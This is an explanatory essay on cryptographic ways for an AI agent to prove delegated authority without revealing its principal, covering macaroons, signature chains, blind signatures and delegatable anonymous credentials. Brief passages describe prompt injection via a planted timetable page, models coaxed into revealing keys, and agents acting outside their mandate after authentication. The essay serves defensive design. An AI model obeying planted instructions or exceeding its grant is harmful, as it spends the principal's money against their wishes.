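# Verifying that an agent serves a principal without the agent remembering who the principal is

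## What has to be proved, to whom, and what the agent may forget

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching, filling in forms, calling other services and spending money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The verifier is whoever must decide whether to accept the agent's claim to be authorised, such as a shop, a bank or another agent. An attestation is any checkable evidence for a claim about the agent. Attestations usually name the principal. The standard pattern, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends over letting agents pose as their users, is an "on-behalf-of" token that identifies both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. This gives auditors a clear trail, but it also reveals the user's identity to every service that reads the token, and many of those services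 need only proof that someone with the right to give permission gave it.

An agent can instead show that it has a principal's authority while neither it nor the verifier holds the principal's name. No single literature covers this. Cryptographers have worked on credentials that hide their holder, operating-system researchers on tokens that carry authority without identity, hardware engineers on machines that report what they run, and lawyers on when somebody must be traceable. People who test language models took it up last. The wider field of agent identity is also fragmented. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. Practice is further behind. The review cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and that 45.6% run them on shared access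 keys.

### One train ticket

Ada lets an agent buy one train ticket for at most 100 euros before 18:00 on Friday. A prepaid voucher covers the price, and the ticket is a barcode that admits whoever carries it, so neither the agent nor the railway needs her name.

The railway needs to know whether someone entitled to do so authorised this agent to make this purchase. Ada wants to know whether the agent works for her or picks the train that earns its maker a commission. The agent is a verifier too, because it has to check where its instructions come from. On Thursday a message arrives telling it to take a later train and send the barcode to a new address. The message may be from Ada, from a colleague who found her laptop open, or from a stranger who planted it on a timetable page in the hope that the agent would take it for an instruction (prompt injection).

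*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines authorisation as a relation between a user *u*, an agent *a*, a permission *p* and a time *t*. Authorised(*u*, *a*, *p*, *t*) holds when *u* owns *a*, *u* has delegated *p* to *a* for a period that includes *t*, and the delegation has not been revoked. The railway needs to know only that Authorised(*u*, *a*, *p*, *t*) holds for some *u* among the people entitled to buy. Much of the relevant cryptography consists of ways to convince a verifier of this without disclosing *u*.

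Ada's question does not fit the formula, because the formula has no term for whether the agent's choices are good for her. The agent's question is whether the *u* behind Thursday's message is the same *u* who made the grant on Monday. The agent could compare the two by name or in some other way, but something has to last from Monday to Thursday.

### What a language model keeps

A language model itself keeps very little from a conversation. It computes its output from the text it is given, and the conversation doesn't change its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Language models are therefore stateless, as Perrier and Bennett (2025) put it in *Position*, meaning that each query is processed on its own unless someone supplies the earlier exchange again. Chat programs do supply it. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for the Claude models, tells programmers to send the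 full history with each request, and adds that the earlier replies in it can be written by the programmer instead of Claude.

So a transcript in which Ada proved who she was on Monday is not, by itself, evidence of who sent Thursday's message, because whoever assembles the transcript can make that part up. Some researchers have still tried to train models to authenticate users through conversation, and their results belong with the other experiments on agents.

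The rest of the agent is data as well. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes the usual construction as a prompt that declares what the agent is, earlier outputs that the software appends or condenses, and perhaps memory logs fetched from an outside database. Anyone with access can copy all of it. Zhao and Zhao (2026) note in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that if an operator copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, so a stable identifier cannot establish which copy is the real one. Their protocol lets only one copy at a time hold the authority to continue, but it works only if the copies cooperate. They say outside services must do the checking when a malicious copy has working credentials. *How to Count AIs* (2026) finds no settled answer to whether an agent that has launched seventeen instances of itself is one agent or seventeen.

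The railway's problem, which doesn't depend on the metaphysics, is that two copies of Ada's agent may each present the same grant for one ticket, and each request looks valid on its own. A single agent can cause the same problem if its operator rewinds it to a point before the purchase, because it then holds a spent permission and has no memory of spending it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case, which bears on which records a verifier needs.

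### Four ways of not remembering

"The agent does not remember its principal" can describe four quite different arrangements.

In the simplest version, nobody ever tells the agent who the principal is. Ada's phone makes the grant and passes on only its terms and a key. An attacker cannot extract from the agent a name it never received, and the privacy does not depend on anyone's good conduct afterwards. The privacy is still incomplete, because if only one person travels from a given village on a Friday evening, the itinerary identifies that person.

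Alternatively, the service can learn who Ada is, use that information to set up the grant, and then erase it. For example, Anthropic has a test feature called message threads, which stores a conversation on its servers. Anthropic says that a thread expires five minutes after its last request and that the company deletes it within an hour of its last use. A user cannot observe the deletion and has to trust that it happened. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software a distant machine is running, can replace part of that trust, but how much it can replace is a complicated question.

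A third arrangement is easy to mistake for privacy because the model keeps nothing between sessions, although the software around it does. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation explains that Claude only asks to read or write a file, and the developer's program does so on storage the developer controls: "Memory lives entirely in your application." A model may accurately reply that it has no record of earlier conversations even though the system it is part of has a folder labelled "Ada", so the model's statelessness gives her no protection.

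Finally, the agent or the railway may keep a handle without a name, such as "customer 7f3a", and use it to recognise the customer when she returns. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) describes the properties such a handle should have. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has no formal standing there. Within one declared scope, defined by realm, audience and purpose, the same person always produces the same handle, but nobody should be able to match handles from different scopes. A valid handle does not prove who the person is or that she approved anything.

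Some deployed products also attach memory to a place. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes an assistant, still in public beta, that stores memory for each chat channel and attaches none to individual users. In a channel with only one human member, this would presumably differ little from attaching memory to that person.

A handle is enough to check Thursday's message. If the agent has stored the public key for the grant's signature, it can require any change of plan to be signed with the same key pair, without knowing who Ada is. But if she used that key pair with every agent and shop, all her dealings could be linked. Bu advises protocol authors to avoid such globally linkable identifiers unless the security property they claim requires one.

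### The cryptographic parts

Five tools recur in nearly every scheme.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and no feasible attacker has more than a negligible chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify the exact terms of a purchase. If someone changes 100 euros to 900, the hash no longer matches. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses hashes this way to tie a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction. Hashing a name does not make it anonymous, since anyone with a customer list can hash each entry and compare.

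A keyed authentication code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce or check the tag. The method is fast, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, so it suits a railway that issues its own vouchers and is the only party that needs to check them. Some capability tokens, which grant authority based on their contents regardless of who holds them, use these codes.

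A digital signature scheme uses a private key to sign messages and a public key to check signatures, so someone who has only the public key can check a signature but not forge one. Under the usual security standard, an attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages it likes still cannot sign a new one. The railway can learn from a valid signature that someone used Ada's key, but not that Ada did, and it learns this only if its software checks the signature. Bu's draft reports that 13 of 22 tests of a public demonstration of one agent communication protocol failed. The faults included receiving programs that accepted invalid signatures. These results are for one version of the code.

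The railway sends the agent a nonce, a random number used only once, and the agent signs it together with its request. Because each nonce is new, a recording of an earlier exchange can't be reused. This is called proof of possession. A bearer token, by contrast, works for anyone who holds a copy. Proof of possession stops a thief who has copied the token without the key, but it can't distinguish between two copies of an agent that both hold the key.

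A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) repeats the standard example of proving that one is over 18 without giving a birth date. Ada's agent would prove that its request falls within a grant made by one of the people who hold a valid voucher, which is almost word for word the railway's "there is some *u*". In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Fernández-Fernández (2026) hypothesises that all agent authorisation can take this form, as a checkable relation between an agent, a request, its context and a policy, with the private attributes hidden. The proof hides Ada only among the people it could be about, so if the railway has sold three vouchers, she could be any one of three people.

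### Five claims that an attestation might support

With these tools the agent can offer the railway or Ada evidence for several different things:

1. A qualified principal made the grant. Someone whom the railway's rules accept, here the holder of a paid voucher, permitted the purchase.
2. The presenter is the one who received the grant, and not a thief with a copy of the file.
3. This request lies within the grant: one ticket, 100 euros or less, before 18:00 on Friday, and no earlier ticket on the same permission.
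4. The stated software is running.
5. The agent's conduct serves the principal.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next, and most of Bu's draft aims to make protocol designers keep them separate. It distinguishes human or organisational authority, the live agent instance and the delegated scope, which correspond to the first three claims above. For each claim, a designer has to state which field carries it, who checks it, what it applies to, how the checker knows it is current and what happens when the check fails. In Bu's worked example, if the check on the user's authority fails, the verifier rejects the request or asks for fresh authorisation. If the check on the live instance fails, it ends the session or reduces what the agent may do. After a successful key check, a gateway may report that the connection holds the enrolled key, but not that the request is authorised.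 *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on.

The draft is a checklist for authors and reviewers. It supplies no mechanism, but it covers cases that are easy to miss. For example, an agent may present a narrow, valid grant but reach the same resource by another route. Suppose Ada's agent shows the railway its 100-euro permission while the browser it controls is still logged in to her account, which has a saved card. The permission is genuine, but it doesn't limit what the agent can spend, because the agent can also use the saved card.

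"The stated software" also needs a more precise definition. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a particular configuration, with its prompt and tools) and the workload (the process running at this moment on this machine). They treat delegated authority as separate from all three. A verifier can have proof that a known process is running and still know little about the instructions in its prompt, which can change from one web page to the next.

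No cryptographic check can prove the claim about conduct. As Otsuka and colleagues write, a perfectly authenticated agent can "still act outside its mandate the moment after authentication completes". An agent can also serve its principal badly while staying inside the mandate. If Ada's agent pays 99 euros for a seat when the same train had one for 40, she loses 59 euros even though a qualified principal made the grant, the right agent presented it, the request was within its terms and the stated software was running.

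## Tokens that grant authority without naming anyone

Most online services decide what to allow by looking up who is asking. If Ada's agent logged in with her password, the railway would find her entry in its list of customers and grant whatever the list permits. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues propose that services ask for proof that a request is authorised instead of asking who is making it. Their *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* is an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops identity standards.

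The simplest proof of this kind is a long random string that the railway issued earlier. The railway looks up what the string permits and doesn't need a name. But if Ada wants her agent to have a narrower permission than her own, she has to ask the railway for a second string. A macaroon is a token that avoids this request because its holder can narrow what it permits without asking anyone.

### A macaroon for one ticket

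Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built the token from a chain of keyed authentication codes. When Ada pays for her voucher, the railway picks a random identifier, *id*, and computes a tag from it with HMAC, a standard code of this type, under a secret key *k* that never leaves the railway. Ada receives *id* and the tag. Her phone then adds the three limits of her grant one after another, each time using the previous tag as the key for the next:

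```
t0 = HMAC(k, id)
t1 = HMAC(t0, "one ticket")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "price at most 100 euros")
t3 = HMAC(t2, "before 18:00 on Friday")
```

The phone sends the agent *id*, the three restrictions in plain text, and t3. It doesn't send t0, t1 or t2.

When the agent presents the token, the railway computes t0 from *k* and *id*, works through the restrictions in order and compares its result with t3. If the two match, nobody has altered the list, and the railway then checks each restriction against the request. It needs no list of customers and only one secret, *k*, which it can use for every voucher because each voucher has its own *id*.

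To drop the deadline, the agent would have to present t2, but it has only t3, and nobody can feasibly recover the key from an HMAC tag. To drop the price limit from the middle of the list, it would need HMAC(t1, "before 18:00 on Friday"), which it can't compute without t1. The agent can, however, add a restriction by using t3 as a key. If it hands the job to a booking service, it can compute t4 = HMAC(t3, "second class only") and pass on t4 in place of t3. Adding "price at most 900 euros" would not raise the price limit, because the railway requires every restriction to hold and the limit of 100 is still on the list. Each holder can therefore pass on less authority than it received but never more, a property called attenuation.

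Attenuation works only if the agent can't get the earlier tags. If Ada's phone backs up t0 to a folder that the agent can read, the agent has the unrestricted voucher. The restriction "one ticket" also has a gap. The railway checks it against each request separately, so the agent can't ask for two tickets at once but can still ask twice. Preventing a second purchase requires a record of what the agent has already spent.

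The railway can't check some conditions itself. Suppose a student union buys vouchers in bulk and wants only enrolled students to use them. It can add a third-party restriction, which requires confirmation from someone else, here the university's login service. The union picks a fresh key *c* and puts two encrypted copies of it into the restriction. The login service can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition to check. The other is encrypted under the current tag, which the railway can recompute. When a student logs in, the service returns a second, short-lived macaroon with *c* as its root key. The railway decrypts its copy of *c* and uses it to check the second macaroon.

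The railway needs no agreement with the university and never learns the student's name, but the login service still identifies the student. Birgisson and colleagues also point out that someone could abuse the mechanism by adding a third-party restriction to a token and watching whether the request succeeds, which may reveal whether the user belongs to a group.

### Chains that anyone can check

A macaroon doesn't work for a hotel that offers a discount to people with railway vouchers, because the hotel would need *k* to check the token, and *k* would also let it issue vouchers. Public-key signatures solve this problem. The railway signs a statement that the holder of key A, Ada's phone, may buy a ticket. The phone signs a second statement that the holder of key B, the agent, may buy one for at most 100 euros before 18:00 on Friday. The agent signs its request with B and attaches both statements.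 Anyone who knows the railway's public key can check the whole chain, and the agent can't remove Ada's limits because it would need a different statement signed with A.

SPKI certificates, from the 1990s, and the newer formats UCAN and Biscuit work roughly like this, but they differ in where the keys come from. In UCAN the recipient supplies its own public key, while in Biscuit, as in the public-key variant that Birgisson and colleagues sketch, the sender can generate a new key pair for each link and hand over the private key with the token. Public-key operations were much slower than HMACs in 2014, when Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. Elliptic-curve signatures, now common, are much faster, especially in key generation, so speed now matters less in choosing between HMACs and signatures.

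These tokens can still compromise privacy. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), a Decentralized Identity Foundation working-group draft that compares standards for delegating to agents, reports that none of the specifications it surveyed hides the parties in a chain. With UCAN and the related zCap format, both the verifier and the agent carrying the chain can see all of it. The draft suggests using fresh keys for every delegation and considers this sufficient for most uses of agents. Fresh keys prevent a hotel from matching Ada's March chain with her April chain, but the railway can still recognise key A if it recorded A when it sold her the voucher. A macaroon's *id* raises the same problem, because it serves as a serial number even if the token contains no name, and the seller may have recorded a name next to that number.

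### Stolen copies

As described so far, Ada's macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it from a log file can buy the ticket. The Decentralized Identity Foundation draft calls bearer tokens dangerous at any layer of an agent system, partly because tokens tend to turn up in logs and in the text a language model is working from.

Birgisson and colleagues describe a restriction that protects against stolen tokens by requiring each request to come with a message signed by a stated key. If Ada's phone adds the agent's public key as a fourth restriction, and the railway sends a new nonce for the agent to sign each time, a thief with a copy of the token can neither sign the nonce nor remove the restriction. Signature chains that end in the recipient's own key have this protection built in. OAuth, the standard most websites use to let one service act for a user at another, has two add-ons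 that do the same. With DPoP, the client signs a proof covering the method and address of each request, while mutual TLS ties the token to the certificate that secures the connection. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2025 security guidance recommends but does not require such binding, and according to the Foundation's draft, most OAuth deployments still issue plain bearer tokens. Madden (2024) notes in a set of slides that OAuth's fields for expiry and for the holder's key can go into a macaroon as restrictions, but gives the lack of any standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

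The agent also has to keep its key secret, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can do so if someone asks cleverly enough. One proposal in their report is to have a conventional program hold the key and sign when the agent asks, so that the agent holds no secrets. But a stranger who talks the model into a purchase doesn't need to steal the key, because the program will sign that request like any other unless it has its own rules about what to sign.

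Proof of possession also doesn't stop a holder from sharing access deliberately. An agent can lend out its key or forward someone else's requests as its own. Both Foundation drafts therefore advise against forbidding further delegation, because holders would then share covertly and make the audit trail inaccurate.

### What the security proofs cover

In *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, López-Alt (2013) defined security for macaroons as a game. The attacker may request any number of tokens with any restrictions. It wins if it produces a valid token that is neither one it received nor an extension of one. The definition therefore covers both forging a token from nothing and widening a token by removing or changing a restriction.

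She proved that no efficient attacker wins with more than negligible probability if the keyed code is a pseudorandom function. A keyed function is pseudorandom if nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish its outputs from random strings. Macaroons need this property because each tag becomes the key for the next step, so it must be as good as a randomly chosen key. She proved the same result for a version built on signature chains, under the standard assumption that nobody can forge signatures.

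The theorem for the keyed version also requires that an attacker who obtains both a broad token and a narrower one derived from it obtain the broad one first. López-Alt explains this as assuming that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt at the start. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who studies the agent's token before deciding to break into Ada's phone, though nobody has shown that such an attacker can forge anything. The results are also asymptotic, meaning that the attacker's chances become negligible as keys grow, and López-Alt notes that anyone deploying the scheme still has to work out the figures for particular key lengths. Third-party restrictions need a stronger kind of encryption that prevents an attacker from turning one ciphertext into another with related contents. Without it, the attacker might obtain a confirmation made under a related key.

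In the proof, a restriction is just a string of bits. The theorem guarantees that the words "price at most 100 euros" are still in the token when it reaches the railway. It doesn't guarantee that the railway's software compares the price correctly or that Ada thought of every limit she needed. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that at first offers only reading and later adds deletion. Tokens issued before the change don't restrict the type of operation, because reading was the only one, so they would now permit deletion unless the service refuses it by default.

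### Karp's argument and the confused deputy

These tokens let a system decide whether to allow a request without knowing who is making it. *From ABAC to ZBAC* (Karp, Haury and Davis, 2009) argues that this is also safer. Identity-based access control comes from time-shared mainframes, where the main aim was to keep users from interfering with one another. People then often ran programs they had written themselves. Today someone else usually wrote the program, and a third party often supplied the data. Yet every program running under Ada's login can use all of her permissions, which is why a virus can delete any of her files.

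Sharing access makes the problem worse. In one of their examples, Alice wants Bob to watch a document for her and has to ask Carol, the owner, to open an account for him. The log then shows that Carol let Bob in, but not that Alice is responsible for him. If Carol is away, Alice is likely to give Bob her own password. Basing access on attributes such as rank or citizenship requires everyone to agree on what the attributes mean. A lengthy effort within the US Department of Defense produced agreement on only 13, mostly identity details such as names and email addresses.

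Karp and his co-authors propose a scheme in which users prove who they are only to their own organisation, which then issues authorisations for use elsewhere. These authorisations need not contain an identity. Ada's employer, for example, might hold a block of travel authority from the railway and pass a small part of it to her. The railway would check both grants, but the employer would still know her name.

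The best-known argument for these tokens concerns a program with more authority than the people it serves. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company also kept its billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

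Hardy argues that no single line of the compiler was wrong. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but could not specify which it was using for each file. The company added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's solution is to use capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and permit access to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability that allowed it.

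Karp and colleagues retell the story with a log file and conclude that confused deputy attacks fail when decisions are based on authorisations. Bucci and colleagues are more careful, noting that if one token covers many files, the user still has to name a file separately, and the system is vulnerable again unless the holder first derives a token for that file alone. Karp edited the Bucci report and contributed to the Foundation's comparison of standards, so neither independently supports his view.

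### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), tested the claim in a small formal programming language. They call a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every memory location that the attacker wants to change, one of two things holds. Either the attacker can't influence what ends up there, or the attacker could have written the same value directly. In their model capabilities do stop the attack on Hardy's compiler, and conventional access control doesn't. But they found three attacks that capabilities leave open:

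- The deputy copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location. The attacker doesn't choose the location, only what goes into it, as when a web server passes hostile input to a database.
- The deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false setting that the attacker can change.
- Memory already holds a capability for a protected location when the program starts, and the deputy uses it to write the attacker's value there.

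In Hardy's case, the attacker tells the deputy where to write, so the attacker must supply a capability. In these three cases, the deputy already has the capability, and the attacker influences only how the deputy uses it.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent all such attacks under two extra conditions. Neither the trusted code nor the initial memory may contain capabilities for the protected locations that interest the attacker. The deputy therefore never holds anything the attacker would want it to misuse, but they say that such restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. However, they let a programmer exempt code that is supposed to act on outside input. In their version of Hardy's story, the compiler needs this exemption because it writes the billing file itself and the amount depends on the user's program.

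A defender of capabilities could answer that the definition is too broad, and that a server that stores bad input fails to check it but doesn't mix up whose authority it is using. The model also differs greatly from tokens sent over a network, so the result carries over only by analogy, though the analogy is close for an AI agent. Ada's agent has to hold the voucher and choose a train by reading pages that strangers can edit. This exposes it to the first of the three attacks, which no token format can prevent. The macaroon does limit the loss from each accepted request to one ticket and 100 euros.

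Rajani and colleagues propose tracking where each value came from and blocking writes to protected locations when an attacker has influenced the value. The full version, which also follows influence through the program's branches, stops all these attacks without requiring either condition, but it takes more computation. It would be hard to apply to a language model, whose output may depend on any of the text it has read. If the agent has opened one untrusted timetable, a strict tracker would have to treat every later purchase as suspect.

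### What a valid token leaves unknown

When t3 matches, the railway knows that the grant comes from a voucher it issued. It doesn't know who narrowed the grant, because a restriction added by Ada looks the same as one added by the agent or a thief. A signature chain shows which key added which limit, but not whose key it is. Bucci and colleagues consider this enough to assign blame, since Ada can hold her agent's operator responsible, the operator can hold the next party responsible, and nobody needs to know everyone in the chain by name. They concede that this is of little use when the last party is an agent that existed for a few seconds and can't be punished.

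Even with proof of possession, the railway can't tell whether the right person is using the token, because a colleague who sits down at Ada's unlocked laptop also has the key.

The railway also does not learn the reason for the purchase. A restriction can refer only to what the railway can observe or a third party will confirm, such as the price and the time. The railway receives the same valid request whether the agent buys a seat on the 17:40 because Ada asked for that train or because it followed an instruction planted on a web page.

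## Anonymous credentials that can be delegated

A macaroon's identifier and the keys in a signature chain contain no name, but the railway can record them when it sells Ada her voucher and recognise them when her agent presents them. It can't recognise a voucher that it signed without seeing. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) proposed such signatures for electronic money, so that a bank could honour its own coins without learning who had spent them.

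### A signature that the signer cannot recognise

The RSA signature scheme works with remainders after division by a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The railway publishes *n* and an exponent *e*. It keeps secret a second exponent *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the number back. To sign a message whose hash is *h*, the railway computes *h* to the power *d*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and comparing the result with *h*.

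For a blind signature, Ada's phone makes up a random serial number, computes its hash *h* and picks a second random number *r*. All results below are remainders after division by *n*:

```
blind      z = h × r^e          phone sends z to the railway
sign       y = z^d = h^d × r    railway sends y to the phone
unblind    s = y / r = h^d      phone keeps s
check      s^e = h              anyone can do this later
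```

Signing turns r^e into r. The phone can then divide out r, leaving the signature the railway would have produced if it had signed *h* openly. The sample program in *Blind Signatures* (2020) computes a signature both ways and gets the same 19-digit number.

An example with small numbers shows why the railway can't recognise the token. Let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose the phone has *h* = 5 and picks *r* = 2. The phone sends 7, the railway returns 28, and the phone divides by 2 to get the signature 14. The signature passes the check because 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and 5 is *h*. The railway's records contain 7 and 28, and the token it later receives contains 5 and 14. But the 7 could equally have come from a token with *h* = 2 and *r* = 26. For every possible *h* that shares no factor with *n*, exactly one *r* fits the record. Because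 the phone chose *r* at random, the record gives the railway no reason to prefer one token over another, however much computing power it has. Chaum's patent, *Blind signature systems*, lists this as an aim: the signer's inability to match tokens should not depend on assumptions about which computations are infeasible.

The railway needs protection too, because Ada must not be able to turn one payment into two tokens. The usual definition of forgery doesn't work here, since even an honest customer ends up with a signature on a message the signer never saw. Pointcheval and Stern (1997) instead required that a user who receives *k* coins be unable to make *k* + 1. They proved this for blind signatures based on the difficulty of factoring, even if the attacker runs many signing sessions at once. Their proof treats the hash function as perfectly random.

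*RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a version for use on the internet. The resulting signatures verify as ordinary RSA signatures in the common PSS format, so a hotel could check one with existing software and the railway's public key. In a draft of the same document, Denis (2023) gives this as an advantage over some earlier anonymous tokens, which could be checked only with the issuer's private key, and notes that Apple's Private Relay uses blind signatures.

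A blind signer can't read the terms it signs. If Ada's phone wrote "price at most 900 euros" into the message, the railway would sign that as readily as a limit of 100. The meaning of the token therefore has to come from the key, with a separate key pair for each kind of voucher. The phone also has to make sure that other customers get the same public key, because a key used only for Ada would identify her. And the token is good for only one anonymous use, because the railway would recognise the serial number if it saw it again. (It also has to keep a list of spent numbers.)

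### Proving possession of a signature without showing it

Ada's agent could use a credential more than once if it could convince the railway that it has a signature while keeping the signature to itself. A protocol by Guillou and Quisquater from 1988 does this for RSA. With the same small numbers, the agent holds the signature *s* = 14 on *h* = 5:

1. The agent picks a random *k*, here 4, and sends *a* = k^e, which is 31.
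2. The railway sends a random challenge *c* smaller than *e*, here 2.
3. The agent replies with *t* = k × s^c, which is 25.
4. The railway checks that t^e equals a × h^c. Both are 16.

An agent that could answer two different challenges for the same *a* must know the signature, because anyone could calculate it from the two answers. The answer to challenge 1 would have been 23, and dividing 25 by 23 with remainders gives the signature, 14. An agent without the signature can only guess the challenge in advance, which works one time in *e*, and repeating the protocol makes guessing correctly every time as unlikely as the railway wants. The railway doesn't learn *s*, because it could have written the exchange itself by picking *t* and *c* first and then calculating the *a* that makes the equation true.

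This hides the signature but not *h*, which the railway would recognise on the second visit. An anonymous credential hides the signed message as well. The issuer signs a list of attributes, one of which is a secret key that only the holder knows. To use the credential, the holder proves in zero knowledge that it knows this issuer's signature on a list that contains "valid voucher", and that it knows the secret key on that list. The proof uses fresh randomness every time, so two showings have nothing recognisable in common. *Practical Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Equivalence Class Signatures* (Mir, Slamanig and colleagues, 2023) requires that nobody can link showings even if issuers and verifiers pool what they know.

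Ada could let her agent use such a credential by giving it a copy, including the secret key. Mir and colleagues compare this to a manager who hands a secretary the company's signing key so the secretary can fill in one form. The secretary can then sign anything, and the manager can take that power back only by cancelling the key for everyone.

### Two games that define delegation

Mambo, Usuda and Okamoto introduced proxy signatures in 1996 to solve the manager's problem. The original signer derives a new signing key from her own and gives it to the proxy, who can't recover the original key from it. Proxy signatures let Ada delegate but don't hide her identity, because the verifier checks the proxy's signature using the original signer's public key.

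A delegatable anonymous credential is meant to do both. Its holder can pass on a narrower credential to someone else, who can pass on a still narrower one, and a verifier learns only which root authority started the chain. Two games define this precisely. *Proof-Carrying Credentials* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts them from earlier work, and its versions are used here.

In the unforgeability game, a challenger creates the root authority and keeps its secret key. The attacker may register users, obtain credentials for them, receive delegations from honest users, take over honest users and watch others present their credentials. It wins if it gets a verifier to accept a presentation of rights beyond those it obtained in these ways, unless it is only replaying a presentation it watched. If the attacker takes over Ada's agent and buys a ticket for 90 euros, it hasn't won, because the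 agent had that right. It would win if it bought a ticket for 101 euros, or bought one with no credential at all.

In the anonymity game, the attacker names two chains that start from the same root and authorise the same request. One might run from the railway to Ada to her agent, and the other from the railway to a company to an employee to the employee's agent. The challenger picks one chain at random and presents its credential, and the attacker guesses which chain it came from. The scheme is anonymous if no efficient attacker guesses right noticeably more than half the time, even if the attacker knows every member of both chains and their keys.

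The two chains must disclose the same facts to the verifier, so the game guarantees nothing about a purchase that includes Ada's home address. The game also uses the same root for both chains, so it doesn't cover a railway that uses a different root key for each customer. It tests only the presentation of the credential, so what the agent learns when it receives the credential needs a separate definition.

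### Carrying the whole chain

Chase and Lysyanskaya showed in 2006 that anonymous credentials can be delegated. They used general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs, and the credentials grew so fast with each delegation that only very short chains were feasible. In 2009, Belenkiy and others made the credential's size proportional to the length of the chain. They used proofs that a holder can re-randomise, turning a proof it has received into a new one for the same statement that nobody can match with the original. Mir and colleagues still consider these proofs too slow and large for practical use.

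Later schemes gained speed by giving up some privacy. In a 2017 scheme by Camenisch and others, the verifier doesn't see the chain, but everyone who receives a credential sees the keys and attributes of everyone earlier in the chain. An agent using this scheme would have a complete record of who had authorised it.

Crites and Lysyanskaya (2018), in *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials from Mercurial Signatures*, avoided most of the computationally intensive proofs with a new type of signature. A holder can change the signature, the signed message and the signer's public key together, and the result is still valid but nobody can link it to the original. However, Mir and colleagues report that someone who delegates a credential can recognise it whenever the recipient uses it. If Ada's employer had passed on the voucher to her, the employer could work with the railway to pick out her journeys.

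The scheme by Mir and colleagues removes this weakness. It signs a list of commitments, one for each level of the chain. A commitment is a value that fixes its contents without revealing them. The signature covers a class of equivalent lists, so a holder can switch to another list in the class and adapt the signature without asking anyone. Each delegation adds one commitment, and a delegator can limit how many more levels may follow. The holder decides which attributes to reveal at each level. Mir and colleagues prove their scheme secure in the generic group model, which assumes that the attacker can't exploit the way a computer represents the mathematical objects. Anonymity holds even if the root authority chose its keys maliciously. But each delegation still makes a showing longer, and the agent can see how long its chain is.

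### One proof in place of the chain

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, Proof-Carrying Credentials, the agent doesn't have to carry the chain. Checking a zero-knowledge proof is a computation, and the result of a computation can itself be proved. A new proof can therefore cover both the latest delegation and a successful check of the previous proof, without being any longer than the previous one.

Suppose the railway grants travel authority to Ada's employer, the employer grants part of it to Ada, and Ada grants one ticket to her agent. The railway signs a commitment to the employer's public key and rights and makes a proof that this signature exists. When the employer delegates to Ada, its software makes a commitment to her key and rights and then a second proof, which establishes that:

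- the first proof was valid for the employer's commitment;
- both commitments contain the keys and rights that they should;
- Ada's rights are a subset of the employer's;
- the employer's key signed this step.

Ada receives the new commitment, the information needed to open it, and the second proof. She doesn't receive the first proof or the employer's signature. Her phone repeats the procedure for the agent.

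To buy the ticket, the agent makes a final proof that it has the secret key for the latest commitment and that it was granted the rights it is using. This proof is tied to the request, which can include the railway's nonce. The railway checks the proof against the root key without learning who is in the chain or how many members it has.

Wang and colleagues also want to hide the earlier chain from the credential's holder, for reasons drawn from lending. If a loan manager could identify the intermediaries who passed down the authority to arrange loans, the manager might refuse an eligible loan because outside records link one of them to a sensitive country, or might bypass an intermediary to avoid paying its fee. In their third game, the attacker plays the final holder and must tell which of two earlier chains produced the credential it received.

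They measured two versions on a desktop computer, with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 delegations. One was built with Halo2, a conventional proof system that a large quantum computer could break. The other was built with Plonky2, which relies on hash functions, and no comparable quantum attack on those is known.

| Version | Time per delegation | Size of final proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
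| Halo2 | 4.4 to 4.8 s | 7.344 KB | about 36 ms |
| Plonky2, 128-bit setting | 1.03 s | 157.9 KB | 3.8 ms |

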